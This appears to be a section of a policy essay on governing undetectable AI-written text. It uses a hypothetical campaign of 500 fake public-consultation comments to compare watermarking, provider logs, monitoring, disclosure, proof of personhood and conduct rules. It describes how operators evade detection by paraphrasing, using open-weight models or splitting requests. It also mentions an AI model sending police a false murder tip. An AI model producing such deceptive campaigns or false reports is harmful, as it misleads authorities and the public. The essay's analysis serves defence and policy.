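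This argument is stronger for comments than for articles. Bogus Bylines reached readers by persuading outlets with existing audiences to publish its articles. These were long enough to watermark, so the difficulty of watermarking short text doesn't explain why they were published. The editors had no reliable way to tell that AI was involved, but they were also deceived about who the authors were and what they wanted.

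Reach is also a poor measure of harassment. In April 2024, Spamouflage used AI to write a post attacking the Chinese dissident Cai Xia, along with ten hostile replies. The operation's own accounts posted all the replies, and OpenAI saw no real accounts join in. The attack counts as a failure on the Breakout Scale because it didn't spread. But ten insults from apparent strangers may frighten their target into silence even if nobody else sees them.

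Careless comment campaigns are also more likely to come to light. Bad Grammar's operators posted the AI's refusals, and Doppelganger's accounts replied "lol" to one another from profiles created on the same day. A campaign that avoided such mistakes, used an open-weight model and built up its accounts slowly would be much harder to find. The Reddit experiment suggests that ordinary readers might not notice it. The reports' finding that AI-written comments seldom worked therefore covers only the comments the companies caught.

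Even so, a rule requiring marks on short text would probably have done little against the campaigns in these reports. The operators were already hiding their location and identity, and they could have reworded a marked comment or switched to a model without a watermark. Investigators found them through their accounts, prompts and mistakes.

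## Ways to govern AI output that cannot be reliably detected

None of the alternatives to marking would reliably keep a batch of short AI-written comments out of a public consultation. The most promising ones check who is behind the comments, not whether an AI wrote them. But marking only some kinds of output has a drawback too, because people may assume that anything without a label is authentic.

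### What people infer from a missing label

Labelling is incomplete even for images and video. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, then posted them on five platforms that had promised to label AI content. The platforms labelled them inconsistently.

People who know that a platform labels AI images can reasonably infer something from a missing label. Suppose 60 of every 100 pictures are real, and the platform labels a share c of the 40 AI pictures and none of the real ones. The chance that an unlabelled picture is real is then

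60 / (60 + 40(1 − c))

If a platform carries 60 real pictures and 40 AI fakes, the share of unlabelled pictures that are real is 60% when it labels none of the fakes, 75% when it labels half, and 94% when it labels nine-tenths. If people believe unlabelled pictures at these rates, they believe 24 fakes with no labels, 15 when half are labelled, and about four when nine-tenths are. Labelling more fakes therefore makes each unlabelled one more believable, but people believe fewer fakes overall.

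The result is worse if people apply the same reasoning to output that nobody labels. Suppose they also read 100 comments, 40 of them AI-written, and wrongly assume that the platform labels half of the AI-written ones. They then believe 30 of the 40 AI-written comments instead of 24.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) measured this kind of inference in *The Implied Truth Effect*, using fact-checkers' warnings. They showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw warnings on half of the false headlines. A warning lowered the average accuracy rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones.

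The effect was larger in a second experiment, which had 1,568 participants and put a "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines. Participants would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones, compared with 29.8% of false headlines in a group that saw no stamps. The increase for unstamped false headlines disappeared when the researchers also stamped three-quarters of the true headlines "TRUE", which made it clear that headlines without a stamp had not been checked.

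AI labels seem to have a similar but smaller effect on images. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users six real pictures and six AI-generated or AI-altered ones. In two of the three groups, half of the AI pictures had a label. Labels reduced the perceived authenticity of labelled pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled pictures by 0.057. Among the unlabelled pictures, the increase was statistically significant only for the real ones, where more trust is appropriate.

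*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

People may also take a label about how content was made as a sign of whether it is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), 1,354 people in the United States and the EU judged 24 social media posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. When some posts had AI labels, participants were better at rejecting false claims next to AI images. But they were more likely to believe false claims next to ordinary photographs and to doubt true claims next to AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

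The main contrary evidence concerns text. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK, which found no significant effect of AI labels on ratings of unlabelled headlines. In the second experiment, the estimated increase was 0.04 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.11. The German result would be about 0.1 points on that scale, which is within the interval, so the experiment can't rule it out.

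These experiments tested labelled images alongside unlabelled ones, or labelled headlines alongside unlabelled ones, so they don't show whether labels on images make people trust unlabelled comments more. That is the main worry when rules cover images better than text.

These studies also don't show whether deceivers switch to unmarked output, because they measured what viewers believed, not what deceivers chose to make. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* conjectures that deceivers might avoid labels to seem more credible. The developers' reports on influence operations don't settle the question either. Operators already used AI mainly for text in 2024, before the EU's marking rules applied, so their preference for text can't have been a response to those rules.

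### 500 comments to a public consultation

Suppose a water authority asks the public about a plan to replace the town's reservoir. A consultancy secretly working for a construction company has an AI write 500 supportive comments, each 60 tokens (about 45 words) long and attributed to an invented resident. The authority also receives 9,500 genuine comments.

In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 AI-written comments to a US government consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of all the comments until he withdrew them. People who saw a sample did no better than chance at telling them from human comments, even though he had used GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards.

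Under the EU's Code of Practice, a 60-token answer needs no watermark. A detector might recognise many of the comments, but it would also flag about 240 genuine ones at a false positive rate of 2.5%, Pangram's highest on very short passages.

The consultancy would make detection easier if it asked a chatbot for 50 comments in a single reply. That reply would be about 3,000 tokens long, so the AI company would have to watermark it. In the simplified watermark model used earlier, with half the tokens free, one comment scores about 3 on average, below the threshold of 4, but all 50 together score about 22. The authority could use the combined score only if it suspected that those comments belonged together, and only if the consultancy hadn't reworded them.

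The table applies the same test to seven other approaches.

| Approach | What it can verify | Main cost | How the consultancy could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | A company's AI produced a matching text | The company stores what its users generate | Use a model whose output nobody logs |
| Monitoring and threat reports | A customer is preparing a deceptive campaign | The company inspects private conversations | Divide the work among accounts and companies |
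| Incident-reporting laws | A developer has reported a serious incident | Staff time, and disclosure of sensitive details | It wouldn't need to, because the campaign is too small to count |
| Disclosure by the user, with audits | What the user declared, and whether its records agree | Honest users may lose credibility | Say nothing and keep no records |
| Proof of personhood | A different person is behind each account | Less anonymity, and exclusion of people without documents | Pay people to lend their credentials |
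| Provenance for authentic material | Which device or organisation signed something | New equipment, and suspicion of unsigned work | Submit unsigned comments like everyone else |
| Rules on conduct alone | Whether someone lied or impersonated others | Investigations, usually after the harm | Hide who paid for the comments |

### Matching a comment to a company's logs

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna and colleagues proposed a way to search an AI company's logs for reworded text as well as exact copies. Software finds the logged answer most similar to a suspect text in wording or meaning and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

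An unaltered copy always matches. The researchers also heavily paraphrased answers of about 300 tokens from three language models. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best search method still caught 96% to 98% of them. They tested the green-list watermark on two of the models and detected it in only 51% to 56% of the paraphrased answers.

Log matching can also work on texts too short for a dependable watermark. In a database of 2 million answers, the software found less than 25% of paraphrased texts when searching with 20 tokens, but its detection rate began to level off at about 50 tokens. The consultation comments are just long enough for this method, although they fall below the 200-token threshold for watermarks.

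A search for exact wording would find unchanged comments with very few false alarms. If the consultancy reworded them, the authority would need a looser search, which would wrongly match about 95 genuine comments at a false positive rate of 1%.

The error rate could be higher in practice, because a popular chatbot produces far more answers than the researchers tested. When they enlarged a database of Wikipedia-style text from 1 million to 15 million entries, detection of paraphrased text fell from 90% to 80%. For text based on books, it fell by only one percentage point. The authority could search only the weeks of the consultation, but many residents might have asked the same chatbot about the same plan then, and a match still wouldn't prove deception.

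Privacy is a bigger obstacle than storage to keeping a searchable log of a chatbot's answers. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's answers would take up 5 terabytes a month, about as much as a portable hard drive holds. But someone with access to the log could, for example, search for a sentence from a colleague's resignation letter to learn whether the chatbot wrote it. The researchers suggest letting only trusted users search, limiting the number of searches, and answering only yes or no.

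Those limits don't bind a court. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that parties to a lawsuit may ask for access to such a database. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in *The New York Times*'s copyright case. Users uninvolved in the case lost control over how long OpenAI kept their conversations.

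The EU's Code of Practice tries to reduce this risk. If a company chooses to keep logs for checking origin, it must limit them to output, give users control over what it records and for how long, and delete the data once it has served its purpose. These safeguards also make the logs less useful against the consultancy. It could opt out of logging, and a log that contains only output wouldn't identify the customer.

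Logs also give AI companies a lot of power, because each company decides who can search its records and outsiders can't easily check an answer of "no match". The authority would also have to ask each company separately.

### Monitoring customers and reporting threats

If a consultancy asks an AI model for comments from 500 invented residents who all support the same plan, the request is suspicious in itself. An AI company that notices the campaign at this stage doesn't need to search for copies of the comments later. Monitoring can therefore provide evidence of the deception and of which customer is responsible, which a watermark isn't designed to show.

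Developers now report covert campaigns voluntarily. A law could require them to monitor for such campaigns, warn the affected organisation and give a regulator the evidence. The authority could then discount the 500 comments before making its decision.

Mandatory monitoring would also flag many innocent people. Suppose a company has 100 million customers, 1,000 of whom run deceptive campaigns. A monitoring system that catches 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else would flag 900 customers correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. Those wrongly flagged might include novelists inventing characters or charities helping their members write to politicians. Staff would have to read private conversations to distinguish them from the deceptive customers, and a company that feared fines might report doubtful cases to protect itself.

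The company would also be judging political activity. It might look harder for foreign campaigns than for those of a large customer, or treat an unpopular movement as suspicious. Independent audits and a right of appeal would help, but the auditors would need access to some of the same private conversations. The consultancy could also try to avoid notice by asking five companies for 100 comments each, or by requesting one comment at a time.

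### Incident-reporting laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Under both laws, the developer reports what it knows about its own model, so neither law depends on anyone being able to recognise AI output.

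Their thresholds are high. In California, critical incidents include losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Neither the 500 fake comments nor the false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would qualify.

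The laws therefore address a different problem, by requiring developers to report extreme accidents they might prefer to keep quiet. A legislature could lower the reporting threshold to include large deceptive campaigns or unauthorised actions by agents. Regulators would learn more but would also receive many more reports, and a developer still couldn't report a case it hadn't noticed.

### Disclosure backed by audits

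A duty to disclose applies to people who use AI, whatever kind of output they produce. By itself, it reveals only the AI use they report. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) cites a study of 7,177 submitted manuscripts, in which 36% of abstracts contained some AI-generated text but only 9% of papers disclosed using AI.

Audits can make disclosure more reliable without a detector. An inspector could examine the consultancy's contracts, invoices, drafts and AI accounts, or question its staff. Audits work better for established businesses than for individuals, and inspectors need a reason to pick a particular business. The EU's disclosure duty for public-interest text could apply to the consultancy, but the consultancy might argue that a comment addressed to an authority isn't published to inform the public.

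The penalty also has to be larger when the chance of getting caught is low. If the consultancy earns €20,000 from the campaign and there is a 2% chance that inspectors catch it, the fine would have to exceed €1 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. Such a fine could ruin a small firm that forgot a label, so a fair law would reserve it for deliberate deception.

Users who honestly label their AI content may be believed less than those who don't disclose it. Altay and Gilardi found that labeling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested labels on text with a representative sample of UK adults and found a similar loss of perceived accuracy, but limited broader effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive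 Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read policy messages that were about equally persuasive with or without an AI label.

More precise labels could reduce the penalty. Altay and Gilardi found that people assumed AI alone had written a headline labeled "AI-generated". The label had no significant effect when the researchers explained that a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its style. A consultation form could therefore ask whether AI corrected a comment, drafted it or invented its content, instead of using a single tick box.

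### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Proof of personhood establishes that each account belongs to a different human. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and hasn't already received a credential, then gives them one to use when commenting.

The credential needn't reveal a name. The person's phone can calculate a code from a secret number and the consultation's web address. The code is the same each time that person comments, so the authority can spot a second comment. Another website would get a different code, so the two sites can't use the codes to link their records.

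With this system, the consultancy would need 500 people's credentials to submit 500 comments. It could still buy them for €10 each, or €5,000 in total, which is little compared with a large construction contract. Proof of personhood would make the campaign slower and riskier, because any of the 500 sellers could expose it. But proof of personhood wouldn't establish who wrote a comment, since a real resident can paste in AI text.

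Credentials showing that a user is a real person work the same way for text, code and agent actions, and they don't depend on the AI company's cooperation. But they could exclude people who have no documents or smartphone, and the issuer could shut someone out of public debate by refusing or cancelling their credentials. World, a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, scans people's irises to confirm that they are unique. Kenya suspended the scans in 2023 and Spain in 2024, partly over concerns about personal data.

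Anonymous speakers have good reason to worry even if a credential hides their names, because they must trust the issuer and the software to work as promised. An employee of the water authority who knows about a safety problem might stay silent rather than take that risk. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets in a case about a woman whose leaflets opposed a school tax. A consultation could reduce the burden by accepting comments without a credential but not counting each one as coming from a separate resident.

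### Provenance for authentic material

People can sign authentic media instead of marking AI output. Some cameras attach signed metadata to a photograph when they take it. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, YouTube shows a "Captured with a camera" notice when such metadata confirms where a video came from. A signature can help show that a photograph is real even when every fake is unmarked.

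Regularly seeing signed photographs may also lead people to stop treating unlabelled pictures as verified, as the experiment with "TRUE" stamps suggests. But those stamps marked claims as true, whereas a camera's signature establishes only how a file was made. Someone can photograph a fake picture on a screen, and anyone who steals a camera's key can sign other images.

People also have to notice the information and believe it. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 adults in the United Kingdom a news article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI image. Some photographs carried a credit, and some AI images carried a label. Many people thought the real photograph was synthetic. Believing an image came from AI reduced demand for the outlet's newsletter by about 10 percentage points, even when the image was a real photograph.

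A signature can endanger a photographer if it reveals who they are. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence, responded to the second draft of the EU's Code by proposing to require information about tools, models and editing steps but treat data that links back to a person separately. The final Code kept the detailed record optional.

A signature can show who vouches for a text, but not how they wrote it. The water authority could sign its notices so that residents could recognise a forged one, and a residents' association could sign its response to the consultation. Neither would expose the 500 comments, because most genuine residents would also send theirs unsigned.

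### Models that run privately

The consultancy could also run an open-weight model on its own computer, so that no AI company would see or log its requests. A laptop that generates 30 tokens a second would write all 500 comments, which total 30,000 tokens, in about 17 minutes.

Weiss's experiment with GPT-2 showed that this kind of campaign doesn't require a strong model, so limiting access to the most advanced models wouldn't prevent it. A government could forbid people from publishing open-weight models without safeguards, but users can alter a model after downloading it, and copies already in circulation would remain. Such a ban would also hurt researchers, small companies and people who run models privately to protect confidential information, and it would give large providers even more control.

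Duties on providers can still catch careless users and those who prefer a convenient commercial service. Many of the operators in the developers' reports used ChatGPT even though free alternatives existed. But those duties most affect the people who are easiest to catch. The authority has to catch a careful operator with evidence from outside the AI system, such as account records, payments and witnesses.

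### Regulating only harmful conduct

Some critics would drop rules about whether content came from AI and punish only harmful conduct, such as fraud, impersonation, harassment or breaking into computers. They argue that a false comment does the same damage whether a person or an AI wrote it. Labelling duties also burden people who use AI for harmless reasons, including those who find writing difficult, while liars ignore them. A rule against impersonation doesn't depend on detecting AI output, and it applies equally to open-weight models, code and agents.

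The consultation example supports this view. The consultancy was wrong to invent 500 residents and hide its client, and this would have been just as wrong if it had paid students to write the comments.

A much larger case shows that such rules can work without proof of AI use. In 2017 the US telecoms regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who hadn't agreed. A 19-year-old student used automated software to submit more than 7.7 million against the repeal. Three marketing companies that supplied fake comments agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties.

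But the attorney general published these findings in 2021, more than three years after the regulator made its decision. Governments usually enforce rules on conduct only after the harm is done, and investigators still have to find out who was responsible. For the 500 comments, they might need a provider's logs or the consultancy's records, so a government that relied on conduct rules would still need some powers to obtain evidence.

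Conduct rules also deal poorly with harm that comes from volume. Someone who uses AI to send an authority 500 sincere, differently worded comments under their own name deceives nobody, but reading them still takes up the authority's time. A limit on comments per person would address this better than a rule against deception, and it would apply whether the comments were written with AI or by hand.

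The case against regulating origin is weaker when people want to know whether they are dealing with an AI. Someone who confides in an apparent friend online may reasonably care that the friend is a chatbot, even if every message is kind and accurate. That supports requiring disclosure when an AI converses directly with people, but not necessarily labeling every paragraph that an AI helped write.

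The authority can also make fake comments less valuable by weighing arguments instead of counting supporters. Then 500 versions of one argument would carry little more weight than a single version. The authority would still need to check factual claims. If a resident reported that the old reservoir had flooded their cellar, for example, an inspector could visit the address.
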